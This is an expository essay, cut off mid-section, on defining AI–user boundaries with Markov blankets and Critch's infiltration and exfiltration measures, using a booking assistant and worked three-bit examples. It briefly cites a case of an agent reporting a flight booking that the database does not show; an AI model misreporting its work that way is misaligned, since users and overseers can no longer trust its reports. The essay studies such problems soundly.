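# Information-theoretic boundaries around AI systems and their users

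## What a deployed AI system consists of, and how information is measured

An information-theoretic boundary is a line between a system and its surroundings, drawn by measuring how much the state of one side reveals about the state of the other. The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks. Some AI safety researchers want to use it to define the boundary between a person and their surroundings. If the flow of information determined that boundary, a designer could require an AI to respect it without first writing down everything that people value. In the literature, "boundary" and "membrane" both refer to the variables through which all influence between a system's inside and its surroundings is supposed to pass.

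A chat assistant has no visible boundary like a cell's membrane or a person's skin. Customers use "the assistant" to mean a set of trained numbers copied onto many machines, plus a control program, text from several parties, other programs that it can call, and files that may outlast the conversation. Researchers and engineers disagree about which of these lie inside the system.

That disagreement gets confused with two others, about what is an agent and what is conscious. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in the usual way, as an autonomous entity that perceives its environment and acts to achieve specified goals. A database can have a sharp boundary and no goals, so finding a system's boundary does not show that it is an agent. The meaning of the word has also shifted. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu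 and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 and 2024 some people already called a language model an agent if a prompt got it to use a calculator, while others required planning, memory and reflection. Consciousness is a separate question, because measuring information flow between two sets of variables does not show whether either set feels anything. The boundary proposals need to settle only what counts as one system, which is the subject here.

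### One request, part by part

A travel agency might offer a booking assistant built on a large language model (a program trained to continue text), and a customer might want to move her Thursday flight to Friday.

Before the user types anything, the agency has written instructions on which airlines it deals with, what tone to take, and when to hand a case to a human. The agency is the operator, the party that configures and runs the system, and its instructions normally come at the start of every conversation, in the system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, divides this layer into system messages, which come from OpenAI, and developer messages, which come from the firm that builds the application. That firm may not know that the system messages exist.

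Her request then arrives as a user message, though a message with that label need not come from a person. In OpenAI's format, the application assigns each message its role, and the user role also covers any other data that someone wants the model to have. Developers can also insert "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models likewise define operators and users by their role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are, so a Claude model that directs other Claude models counts as their operator or user.

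The scaffolding sits between the customer and the model, and consists of the prompts, control code and context management that turn a model into an agent. It puts the messages in order, adds descriptions of the available tools, sends everything to the model and acts on the model's output. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffolding". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tools, format) and "harness" for what makes the agent run. The broader sense, which covers both layers, is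 more useful for questions about boundaries because both lie outside the trained model and affect what reaches it.

The servers then process the bundle using the weights, the trained numbers that define the model. Nothing the customer types changes the weights. Each run of the calculation, called a forward pass, takes the text so far as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. In the simplest arrangement, a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes.

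Much of the arithmetic in each pass would repeat the pass before, so the servers cache intermediate results. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes rules that extend this to whole requests. An entry lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at extra cost, and each use renews it. A later request can use the entry only if its opening is completely identical. Two customers of the travel agency can therefore use the same stored results for the agency's instructions, although different organisations never share a cache. The reply is the same with or without the cache. The cache complicates drawing a boundary because conversations physically share it, but it carries nothing between them that shows in the text.

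The model cannot open the airline's booking system itself, but it can generate a message addressed to a tool. In OpenAI's format, the message has the tool's name in its recipient field. The scaffolding runs the named program, appends the result to the conversation as a tool message and calls the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as over. Some calls have effects that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Physical location is a poor guide to which components belong to the same system. For example, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a product whose harness runs separately from the sandbox where code executes, with a log of every model call, tool call and result connecting them.

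The assistant may also look up the customer's preferences. By default, each session on Anthropic's agent platform starts fresh, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends. A memory store keeps information between sessions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes it as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary directory, which it reads and writes with the same file tools it uses for everything else. Operators can make a store read-only and attach it to many sessions, and according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can work on one store at the same time. A note that this customer prefers aisle seats may therefore come from her own earlier conversation or from a different agent.

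Hu and colleagues write the loop as a formula. The action at step t is a = π(o, m, Q), where π is the agent's policy, o is what it observes, m is what it retrieves from memory and Q is the task. They number the agents from 1 to N and give the environment its own symbol, so anyone who uses the notation has already decided where each agent ends. Their own placement of memory is inconsistent. In their list of possible actions, they class editing a shared memory buffer as manipulating the external environment, but a page later they define memory as a system that belongs to the agent.

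The reply comes last. Some models first write out reasoning that the customer and the agency see only in summary, if at all. The reply can also misstate what happened. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but success is judged by whether the database contains a reservation.

| Part | Does it change during use? | Who or what can change it? | Do several conversations share it? |
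|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Rarely within a conversation | The operator; the model's developer for its own layer | Yes, all those of one product |
| User's message | New at every turn | The user, or a program that fills the user's role | No |
| Scaffolding | The code stays fixed between releases; the text it assembles grows and shrinks | The operator or the firm that supplies the code | The code yes, the assembled text no |
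| Weights | No | The developer, by further training | Yes, all those that run on the model |
| Forward pass | Lasts for one token | Nobody directly; weights and text determine it | No |
| Cached intermediate results | Yes, and they expire within minutes or an hour | The serving software | Yes, if the opening text is identical and the customer account is the same |
| Tools and the records behind them | Yes | The model through its calls, the operator, outsiders | Often |
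| Memory store | Yes, unless it is read-only | The agent, the operator, other agents with access | Often |
| Reply | The model generates it once; it then becomes part of the text | The model, and any filter in the scaffolding | No |

### Two cases where the edge matters

Suppose a laboratory reports that the booking assistant refused 98 of 100 attempts to extract another passenger's data. That result applies to the model and its harness together, since, as Anthropic's engineers point out, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating both. If the agency rewrites its instructions next week, or fills a memory store that was empty during the test, it is running a system the laboratory never tested, even though the model's weights are the same. Even a small change can matter. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that changing a single instruction shifted the scores of an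 otherwise identical agent. Where the agent ends is also debatable. Rodionov counts the small client program that carries actions to the environment as part of the agent, but another engineer might well have placed it outside.

The second case concerns a person. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post that distils work by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, defines a violation of someone's boundary as infiltration, which is influence that reaches a person's inside without passing through the part of the boundary that perceives. Light that reaches the brain through the eye is therefore not a violation. Suppose the customer relies on a file of notes for every appointment and promise, and the assistant quietly changes an entry. If the file belongs to her surroundings, this is not infiltration, because she will read the new entry with her own eyes, but if the file is part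 of her, as her memory is, the assistant has reached inside her boundary. An AI instructed to respect that boundary needs a way to tell which applies, and the definition of a violation does not provide one. The post notes in a footnote that nobody has a clear way to specify the environment in advance, and defines it as roughly everything in the universe except the human, which still leaves open where the human ends.

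### Entropy, mutual information and the Markov blanket

The formal work aims to settle such cases by measurement. It relies mainly on four quantities, which can be explained using coins.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values x that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads with probability p the formula becomes the binary entropy function,

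h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

with h(0.1) = 0.469 and h(0.2) = 0.722 bits. The more lopsided the coin, the less there is to learn from a toss. A coin with two heads has entropy zero, and so do the weights of a deployed model as long as nobody retrains or replaces it. This has an uncomfortable consequence. A quantity that never varies shares no information with anything, however much depends on it.

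Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Toss a fair coin X, and let a second coin Y copy it with a 10 per cent chance of error. Each coin alone has 1 bit and the pair has 1.469, so they share 0.531 bits. With an error rate of 20 per cent they would share 0.278. The number is the same whichever coin comes first in the formula, so it cannot tell an observer which one copies which. For that one needs the order in time, or an intervention: turn one coin over by hand and watch the other.

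Conditional mutual information is what two variables still reveal about each other once a third is known:

I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Z|Y) − H(X,Z|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone has looked at Y. A third coin, Z, copies Y with a 20 per cent chance of error. X and Z share 0.173 bits, because X's result tends to be passed on to Z through Y. Once someone has looked at Y, the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits about X, 0.722 bits about Z and 1.191 bits about the two together. X and Z then share 0.469 + 0.722 − 1.191 = 0 bits, so X reveals nothing about Z beyond what Y already did.

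Conditioning on a third variable can also make two independent variables dependent. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins independently, and a light shows whether they match. The mutual information between the coins is zero. But anyone who has seen the light can work out either coin from the other, so the mutual information conditional on the light is one bit.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent of each other. With V for the inside, E for the environment and B for the blanket, the condition is

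I(V;E|B) = 0

In the chain of copying coins, Y is a Markov blanket between X and Z. In the example with the light, the two coins are independent without conditioning but dependent given the light, so the light is not a blanket between them. Adding a variable to a blanket can therefore stop it from being one.

A blanket can also fail to varying degrees. If a wire connects the first coin in the chain directly to the last, so that Z always shows the same face as X, then Y no longer separates them. Knowing Y still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, but also knowing Z now removes all of it, so I(X;Z|Y) rises from 0 to 0.469 bits.

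For the booking assistant, the natural candidate for a blanket is the text that passes between the customer and the model. Given all of that text, the customer's unspoken reasons for preferring Friday should provide no further information about the next token. If the assistant also reads a memory store containing a note on those reasons from an earlier session, the text alone is no longer a blanket, but whoever models the situation can choose to include the store in the blanket.

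## Boundaries defined by how much information leaks through them

A modeller who can put the memory store on either side of the boundary can compare the two choices with a measure from Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch measures in bits how far a set of variables falls short of being a Markov blanket, so an imperfect boundary can still count as one. He means the idea to cover more than bodies, and Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* collects his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border.

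### The definition

Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its viscera, or inside, from everything else. The boundary splits into active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward. The boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain all of these properties, including the decision-making itself.

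The mathematics begins with W, the complete state of the world. Time moves in steps, and the world is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Together with a starting distribution, it determines φ, the probability of each possible history. Critch acknowledges that relativity and quantum mechanics don't fit this picture, but he doubts that leaving them out makes the concept useless.

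A set of functions then translates W into four variables: the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The translation must be one-to-one, so that the four variables together contain everything in W without duplication. A contains whatever the viscera mainly control, which Critch interprets as the system's actions, and P contains whatever the environment mainly controls, which he interprets as its perceptions. The variables don't have to correspond to regions of space.

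With a perfect boundary, the environment never acts directly on V or A from one step to the next, and the viscera never act directly on P or E. Other influences are fine. P can act on A without going through V, as in a reflex, and A can act on P, as when someone watches their own hand move. Real boundaries are never perfect. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the examples of airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they can't prevent, and of brain waves, which spread into the surrounding fields. Critch therefore measures the two forbidden kinds of influence:

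Infil(φ) = Agg I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P)

Exfil(φ) = Agg I((P′,E′); V | A,P,E)

A prime marks the next step, and Agg combines the values from all the steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is the number of bits by which seeing the environment would improve a prediction of the system's next viscera and next action, made by an observer who already knows everything about the system's present state. Exfiltration is the number of bits by which seeing the viscera would improve a prediction of the surroundings at the next step, made by an observer who already knows everything else about the present. Each measure has a direction because its formula compares one side's present with the other side's future.

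If A and P are empty, infiltration becomes I(V′;E|V), a quantity already used in theoretical biology. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses it to measure how far a system is from being "informationally closed". *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces informational closure to a 2006 paper by Bertschinger and colleagues. Krakauer and colleagues caution that closure doesn't imply causal independence, and this applies to Critch's version too. Sunlight may drive the opening of a flower, but if the daylight is perfectly predictable from the flower's internal clock, observing the sun doesn't improve a prediction of the flower's next state, so infiltration is zero.

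### The shared-note example

Nobody can write down the complete state of the real world, so we compute the definition on a world of three bits. The user holds a bit U, which a fair coin resets at every step. A note M takes the value of U with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays the same. The assistant's context C copies the note one step later, so C′ = M. U could represent whatever is on the user's mind, M a line in a shared file, and C what the assistant last read there.

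The assistant never writes anything, so it has no active boundary, and exfiltration is zero in all four cuts below. Once the process has settled down, its statistics are the same at every step, so the average and the maximum over time are equal.

Suppose the note and the context are both inside the assistant, so V = (M, C) and E = U. The next context equals the present note, so only the next note is uncertain. The note changes if the user's bit differs from it (probability 0.5) and overwrites it (probability 0.2), so the probability of a change is 0.1. An observer who knows only the inside therefore has h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty. An observer who also knows U has no uncertainty when U equals M and h(0.2) = 0.722 bits when it doesn't, or 0.361 bits on average. The infiltration is the difference, 0.108 bits per step.

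If the note is instead part of the environment, then V = C and E = (U, M). The next context equals the present note, but the observer knows only the present context, which is the previous note. Since the note changes one time in ten, the observer has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next context. Observing the environment reveals the present note and removes all of this uncertainty, so the infiltration is 0.469 bits.

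If the note is the passive boundary, with V = C, P = M and E = U, the observer already knows M and can predict the next context exactly. The user's bit adds no information, so the infiltration is zero. It is also zero if the user, the note and the assistant are all inside, because there is then no environment.

| Where the note goes | V | P | E | Infiltration (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
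| Inside, with the context | M, C | none | U | 0.108 |
| In the environment | C | none | U, M | 0.469 |
| Passive boundary | C | M | U | 0 |
| Inside, with the context and the user | U, M, C | none | none | 0 |

With the note as the passive boundary, the measure confirms the intuition that the user affects the assistant only through the note.

The example also shows why the formulas compare one step with the next. The ordinary blanket condition, I(V;E|B) = 0, compares variables at a single moment, so it can hold even though the user regularly writes in the note. For the cut with the note inside and no boundary, an empty set counts as a perfect blanket, because the user's bit is fresh and shares no information with the note or the context at any given moment. Infiltration for the same cut is 0.108 bits, because it measures the effect of the present U on the next M.

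### Decisions, and a boundary that keeps itself going

The fourth property, about decisions, requires more definitions. A decision rule r takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. The true transition function also depends on E, so the rule is wrong to the extent that the environment's influence gets past the passive boundary. Critch measures the mismatch with a description error, which must be zero exactly when the rule and the true function agree. So if some rule has zero description error, there is no infiltration.

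He leaves the choice of error measure open and gives two examples. One is the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits of surprise for someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. With this second measure, the infiltration at any step equals the average error of the best possible rule. It is the error that comes from describing the system as if it decided for itself, using only what it is and what it perceives. In the cut with the note inside, the best available rule predicts that the context will copy the note and that the note will flip with probability 0.1. When U equals M, the note can't flip, and the rule's error is 0.152 bits. When U differs from M, the true probability of a flip is 0.2, and the error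 is 0.064 bits. The average is 0.108 bits, the same as the infiltration.

Low error doesn't mean good decisions. A chess program that reliably loses its queen on move six would fit its rule very well.

The decision rule must also keep fitting over time, which makes the definition deliberately circular. If the total error over a period stays small, then infiltration stayed small throughout, and the system's own states and actions did not stop the rule from describing it later. A bacterium that swims into acid and dissolves fails this test. Critch justifies the requirement by selection, since systems that act to preserve themselves last longer and so become more common. He also defines a corresponding "situation rule" for the surroundings, which predicts the next P and E without using V. It works when exfiltration is small, and he suggests that a system with a good situation rule has a niche,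 an environment hospitable enough for it to persist.

### Too many boundaries with no leak

Two of the four cuts have zero leakage, but one of them is useless. It puts the whole world inside the assistant, so nothing is left outside to exchange information with. The requirement about decisions doesn't exclude this cut either, because the decision rule can then be the world's transition function, which has no error.

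Ties like this are common. Each of the three variables can play any of four roles (V, A, P or E), which gives 64 assignments, and 36 of them have neither infiltration nor exfiltration. Most of those 36 are absurd. For example, the assistant and the note can both be environment with nothing inside, or all three variables can be passive boundary.

Requiring something inside and something outside leaves only two of the 36 cuts in this example, but the requirement is too weak when the world also contains things that affect nothing else, as any real world does. In one of the two cuts, the assistant is inside and the note is its passive boundary. In the other, the user is inside and the note is the user's active boundary. These are the same line seen from its two sides. If we add a fourth bit, a coin that someone tosses in another room and that affects nothing, then the user, the note and the assistant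 can all be viscera with the coin as their environment. This cut has an inside, an outside and no leakage.

Another candidate is to prefer the smallest boundary. Statisticians call a minimal Markov blanket a Markov boundary. Preferring it makes sense once someone has decided what is inside. For example, the smallest set that separates the context from the user is the note. If the inside hasn't been decided, this preference makes matters worse, because the smallest boundary is the empty one around everything.

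Krakauer and colleagues had a different aim, to find biological individuals in measurements without assuming in advance what they are, but they ran into the same problem. They measure autonomy as I(S′;S), the information that a system's present state carries about its next one, and prove that it never falls when the system grows. They therefore propose to stop enlarging the system once an addition no longer improves prediction. They expect to reach such a point because adding a second person's limbs to a model of the first person shouldn't help much, but this doesn't happen in the shared-note world. The context alone has an autonomy of 0.531 bits, the context and note together have 1.000, and adding the user raises it to 1.108. The leak also falls at each step, from 0.469 to 0.108 to zero. By both of their measures, the system should keep growing, so the procedure absorbs the user into the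 assistant.

They also define non-trivial informational closure, which is meant for exactly this kind of case. It subtracts the leak from the total information that the environment carries about the system's next state:

NTIC = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S)

*Neural Coarse-Graining* (2016) gives a short derivation of the score, which is high when a system shares a lot of information with its surroundings but already contains that information itself. A system with no environment scores zero, so the trivial answer no longer gets the highest score. But in the shared-note world, the highest score goes to the cut that leaks the most, which is the context on its own, with 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The context and note together score zero. The score also can't be applied to the cut with the note as passive boundary, because it doesn't allow for a separate boundary.

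These failures in a three-bit world show that minimising leakage cannot pick out a boundary by itself, and that plausible extra criteria can conflict, though some extra criterion might still work. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, a paper on the extended mind, argues that in living agents the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary", and treats this as support for its view that minds can spread beyond the skull. That view may be right about minds, but it is little help to an engineer who has to tell an AI which variables it must leave alone.

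### Garrabrant's objections

Scott Garrabrant, who developed Cartesian frames, an earlier way of dividing the world into agent and environment, called Critch's post his favourite reading on LessWrong in a year. He had been treating the separation of inside and outside as symmetric, which he already knew was a mistake, but he learned from the post how much it mattered. He also objected to how the definition is built, both in comments under the post and in a companion piece.

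Garrabrant thinks it is wrong to force the boundary into an active and a passive part. He would define the active part as the smallest piece that carries all the information from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest piece that carries all the information from the environment, and let the two overlap. Critch replied that his informal description already tolerates some mixing, since it depends only on which side *primarily* controls a feature. He suggested that, given a fine enough list of features, the Shapley value, a game theory formula that divides the credit for a joint result among its contributors, could measure how much the viscera and the environment each control a feature. Every feature would then go to one side. Garrabrant admitted that he had been responding to an old draft, but he still expected some features to belong to both sides or to neither, and found the forced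 split "a little too approximate".

A small change to the shared note example supports him. Suppose the assistant writes too, so that at each step the note takes the user's bit with probability 0.2, takes the assistant's bit with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays the same. If the note is the assistant's passive boundary, the assistant's writing counts as an exfiltration of 0.047 bits. If it is the active boundary, the user's writing counts as an infiltration of 0.099 bits. Even a clear result from the Shapley value wouldn't help, because either assignment leaves a leak. Yet the note still completely separates the two parties, because given the note and the context, the user's bit adds no information about the next context, and the context doesn't help predict the user's next bit. The leak comes entirely from requiring the channel to be one-way. People and assistants often edit the same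 documents, so this case is not unusual.

Garrabrant objects to physical nodes because they make a boundary divide objects rather than states. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) contrasts two ways of pointing at an agent. One is to list the objects that belong to it, which splits the set of objects R into two groups, R = a ⊔ e. The other is to split the possible *states* of the world into two independent coordinates, S = A × E. Every split of the objects yields a split of the states, but some splits of the states don't come from any split of the objects. For instance, the state of two coins is fully described by the face of the first coin and whether the two match, but the second coordinate doesn't correspond to any set of coins. For a gene, a meme or an algorithm, there may be no list of objects to start from. Garrabrant also thinks that starting with a given set of objects settles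 half the problem in advance, possibly wrongly, though he concedes that this argument is weaker than it sounds.

Critch agreed that boundaries should be able to ignore the physical division into particles, as the boundaries between social groups do. He proposed "part" for a piece of the object list and "factor" for a coordinate of the state, and Garrabrant fully accepted his answer. The objection therefore applies more to Critch's diagrams, which look like wiring between components, than to his formulas, where V, A, P and E can be any functions of the world that satisfy the one-to-one condition. That freedom is also relevant to a problem raised in Demski (2023), *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. An animal that walks across a field leaves any fixed set of places behind, so a blanket made of places can't follow it. One reply in the discussion was that Critch's boundary can move with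 the animal because it is a function of the world's state. The drawback of this freedom is that different translations of the same world can give different amounts of leakage.

The remaining objection is to the assumption of linear time. Garrabrant suspects that time and boundaries are both about one thing screening off another, which makes it risky to assume a notion of time when defining boundaries. He suggests, for example, that the history of how an agent developed might count as part of its boundary, because that history is what makes the agent independent of its surroundings. A model that uses only the previous time step can't express this. Neither Garrabrant nor Critch offers a version without linear time, though Critch concedes that the post's timeline is a simplification, and Garrabrant allows that saying something interesting with a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing.

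Besides its treatment of time, Critch's definition differs from Cartesian frames in two ways. A frame divides the world into agent and environment, whereas Critch adds a boundary between them that has its own state. Garrabrant also defines independence by what is possible, without using probabilities. The second difference matters for rare events. If the user overwrote the note once in a million steps instead of once in five, the infiltration would shrink almost to nothing, but the user's bit would still affect which futures are possible. A designer who worries about unlikely catastrophes may therefore prefer Garrabrant's stricter definition.

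### How Friston uses blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston popularized Markov blankets well before the AI safety community took them up, and his diagrams look almost the same as theirs. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides the world into external, sensory, active and internal states, which correspond to Critch's E, P, A and V. In the simplest version, external states directly influence only sensory states, and internal states directly influence only active states, apart from influences within each group. Critch's diagram leaves out the same arrows, but Friston's model uses continuous time.

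The two approaches use the partition differently. Friston and colleagues start from equations of motion with random noise and look for systems that settle into a steady pattern. They show that if some variables don't influence others directly, then under certain conditions the steady pattern contains the independencies that make a blanket. They take such a separation as necessary and sufficient for something to exist as a distinct thing. For each sensory state there is a most likely internal state, which can be read as encoding a probability distribution over what is going on outside. The internal and active states then behave as if they were minimising free energy, which gives the theory its name. Free energy is an upper limit on how improbable the system's own states are. Friston and colleagues present this description as applying to anything with the right partition, much like the principle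 of least action in physics, and say that as mathematics it can't be falsified. However, the straightforward version needs more internal states and more active states than sensory ones, so it would not apply to the assistant in the shared-note world, which has one internal bit and no active ones.

Critch wants to use the partition without assuming that living systems minimise free energy, an assumption he calls a crucial mistake. He gives three reasons. First, many organisms settle for good enough. Second, organisms can bargain with each other to save energy and spend it on whatever goals they have, which a theory of energy minimisation misses. Third, he thinks real organisms persist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, rather than because they avoid surprise. He also finds Friston's writing "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision. The second reason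 looks the weakest, at least against the 2022 paper, where free energy is defined in terms of probabilities and has no direct connection with the energy an organism gets from food.

Critch's blankets are approximate, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) notes that the blanket condition in Friston's framework can also be relaxed. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) goes further and gives every point in space a score between 0 and 1 for how well a local blanket separates inside from outside. It argues that the free energy account can be formulated only where the score is below 1, meaning that some information still gets across. Critch treats this leakage as a flaw in the boundary, but in this paper a system needs it to infer anything about its surroundings.

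### Are these boundaries arbitrary?

Critch wants the definition for moral and strategic reasons as well as technical ones. Mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone, even to people who disagree about what is valuable. If those concepts are enough to define a boundary, very different agents could recognise and agree on the rule "respect boundaries" without first sharing each other's tastes. He calls it a Schelling concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a solution that people converge on because it stands out. He predicts that groups of living systems will tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, and he allows for crossings that a system's own decision rule permits. He labels all this speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem in it.

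The claim is right about the unit of measurement. Nobody's preferences enter the calculation of 0.108 bits. But a measurement also needs something to measure, and the definition takes a good deal as given:

- the set of world states, and the length of a time step, which Critch leaves for future work;
- the transition probabilities and the starting distribution, which together give φ;
- the functions that turn the state of the world into V, A, P and E, including the split between A and P;
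- the way of combining leaks over time;
- the size of leak that still counts as approximately none;
- for the decision-making part, a family of candidate rules, an error measure and a period over which the rule has to fit.

Facts about the world might settle some of these. For example, physics might determine the true transition probabilities. Others are up to whoever applies the definition. If a system leaks one bit at a single known moment and nothing in the other 999 steps, its average infiltration is 0.001 bits and its maximum is 1 bit. Which of these matters depends on whether that bit was a typing error or a password. Whoever applies the definition must also choose how much leakage to tolerate. The shared note can be part of the assistant's inside while the user stays outside if the limit is 0.11 bits per step, but not if it is 0.1.

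## How the modeller's choices change where the boundary falls

Before measuring leakage, the modeller chooses which variables describe the world, what probability to assign to each of its possible histories and how long a time step lasts. Afterwards, the modeller chooses how much leakage to tolerate. Any of these choices can move the boundary, even if the world itself doesn't change.

### Variables

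In the shared-note example, three bits describe the world: the user's bit U, the note M and the assistant's context C. Suppose another modeller replaces M with N = M XOR U, which is 0 when the note matches the user's bit and 1 when it doesn't. This loses no information, because anyone who knows N and U can work out M. The new description therefore also meets Critch's one-to-one condition.

Infiltration was zero with M as the passive boundary, but it rises to 0.469 bits when N is the passive boundary, with the context inside and the user's bit, U, outside. The next context still equals the present note, but N shows only whether the note matches U, which the observer can't see. The observer is therefore as uncertain about the next context as when the note belonged to the environment, and learning U again removes all the uncertainty.

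N = M XOR U and M = N XOR U are equivalent, so there is no arithmetic reason to consider N more contrived than the note M. To someone whose instruments recorded N, M would look like the contrived variable.

There is a limit to the damage that recoding can do. Since V, A, P and E together make up the whole state W, infiltration at a single step equals

H(V′,A′ | V,A,P) − H(V′,A′ | W)

and E appears here only as part of W. The modeller can describe the environment in any way at all without changing the result, as long as the description is complete. Relabelling the values within any one part changes nothing either. The trouble comes from mixing variables across the line, as N does by putting some of the user's bit into the boundary.

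Leaving out a variable can hide infiltration entirely. A modeller who records only the user (U) and the context (C) finds no infiltration even when there is no boundary, because the user's bit takes two steps to reach the context and the formula measures influence over only one. The assistant would then seem closed to the user who drives it. Critch rules this out by requiring the model to include the complete state of the world, but nobody can do that for a real assistant.

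The best reply to the recoding is that M and N come about differently, even though they carry the same information. Given the complete present, the next note and the user's next bit are independent, because each has its own cause, but the next N still shares 0.639 bits with the user's next bit, because N is partly made of U. A modeller could therefore reject any description in which variables depend on each other at the same instant, on the grounds that influence takes time to travel.

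This rule excludes N but allows other odd variables. Let X = U XOR C, and describe the world by X, M and C. Given the complete present, the next values of all three are independent, so X passes. Yet exfiltration is 0.050 bits per step when the context is inside, the note is the passive boundary and X is outside, even though the assistant never writes anything in this world. This happens because predicting the next note requires the user's bit, and an observer who has only X and the note can recover that bit better by also looking at the context.

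Counting direct influences would also exclude X. In the ordinary description, the next note depends on two variables, the current note and the user's bit, but with X it depends on all three. So a preference for few and separate mechanisms selects the ordinary variables here, without relying on anyone's views about notes or users.

I think this reply mostly works for the example, but it doesn't restore the claim that information alone fixes the boundary. The preference is an addition to Critch's definition, and applying it requires knowing the mechanisms. The preference can also result in a tie. If someone tosses two fair coins afresh at every step, the two faces are independent of each other, and the first face is also independent of whether the faces match. Describing the coins by their two faces therefore takes as many influences as describing them by the first face and whether the faces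 match.

### Probabilities, time steps and tolerated leaks

Infiltration is an average over histories, so it depends on their distribution. Suppose the note still takes the user's bit with probability 0.2, but that bit is now 1 only once in a hundred steps. With note and context inside the assistant, infiltration falls from 0.108 to 0.013 bits, which passes a tolerance of 0.1. If the user's bit never changes, as when a tester always uses the same scripted customer, the note settles on the same value and every cut has zero leakage.

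Nobody knows the true distribution for a booking assistant, though physics may determine one that the modeller only has to discover. A more practical approach is to set the user's bit with a fair coin, so that the result reflects the mechanism and not the habits of a particular group of customers. This brings the figure back to 0.108. The tester still has to decide which inputs to try. Perhaps one customer in a million pastes in a hostile document, and whether the test should include her depends on what the boundary is supposed to protect against.

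Lengthening the time step can create a leak where there was none. Suppose the modeller uses the clean cut, with the note as passive boundary, but samples the world only every second step. Between samples, the user's bit can get into the note and from there into the context. The modeller, who knows only the old note, finds an infiltration of 0.108 bits per sample. Sampling every third step gives 0.032 bits, and sampling every tenth gives less than 0.001. Almost any boundary looks clean when the samples are far enough apart, because the world's state then carries almost no information about its state at the previous sample.

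This may be easy to overlook because the intuition behind Markov blankets comes from networks without loops or time, as *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) points out.

There are two good replies to the problem of choosing a time step. First, a computer, unlike a brain, has a natural shortest step, and for a language model the modeller could choose one token. Second, the modeller can sample slowly but record the boundary's whole history between samples. For example, infiltration returns to zero if the modeller reads the context every second step but the note at every step. However, an assistant and its user still run at different speeds. A model may produce hundreds of tokens before the user has finished reading the first sentence, so a step that suits one suits the other badly.

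A modeller could avoid choosing a limit on the tolerated leak by ranking the candidate boundaries from least to most leaky. But a boundary around the whole world would always rank as the least leaky, so ranking helps only after someone has drawn up a sensible shortlist. If the shortlist has a large gap in leakage, say between 0.001 and 0.4 bits, almost any limit gives the same answer.

A modeller who sets a limit in bits per step also has to specify how long a step is. A leak of 0.01 bits per step adds up to 100 bits over ten thousand steps, more than most passwords contain. Bits also don't measure importance, so the one bit that determines whether a customer's payment goes through counts the same as a bit about her preferred font.

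### An agent that moves

All the examples so far use a fixed list of variables and assign each one permanently to one part. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, which the alignment researcher Abram Demski posted in November 2023, reports Sam Eisenstat's argument that a fixed assignment can't work for anything that moves in response to its surroundings.

Eisenstat starts from a graph whose nodes stand for the physical properties of small regions of space and time, with arrows for direct influence. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes in this graph. This works for a rock that stays put or a train on a timetable, since the modeller can mark in advance which regions each will occupy. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary of a conversation with Demski, gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what startles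 it. The model has to represent both possibilities. If the blanket encloses both landing places, it also encloses some empty air. If it encloses only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper, the grasshopper is outside it after the first hop.

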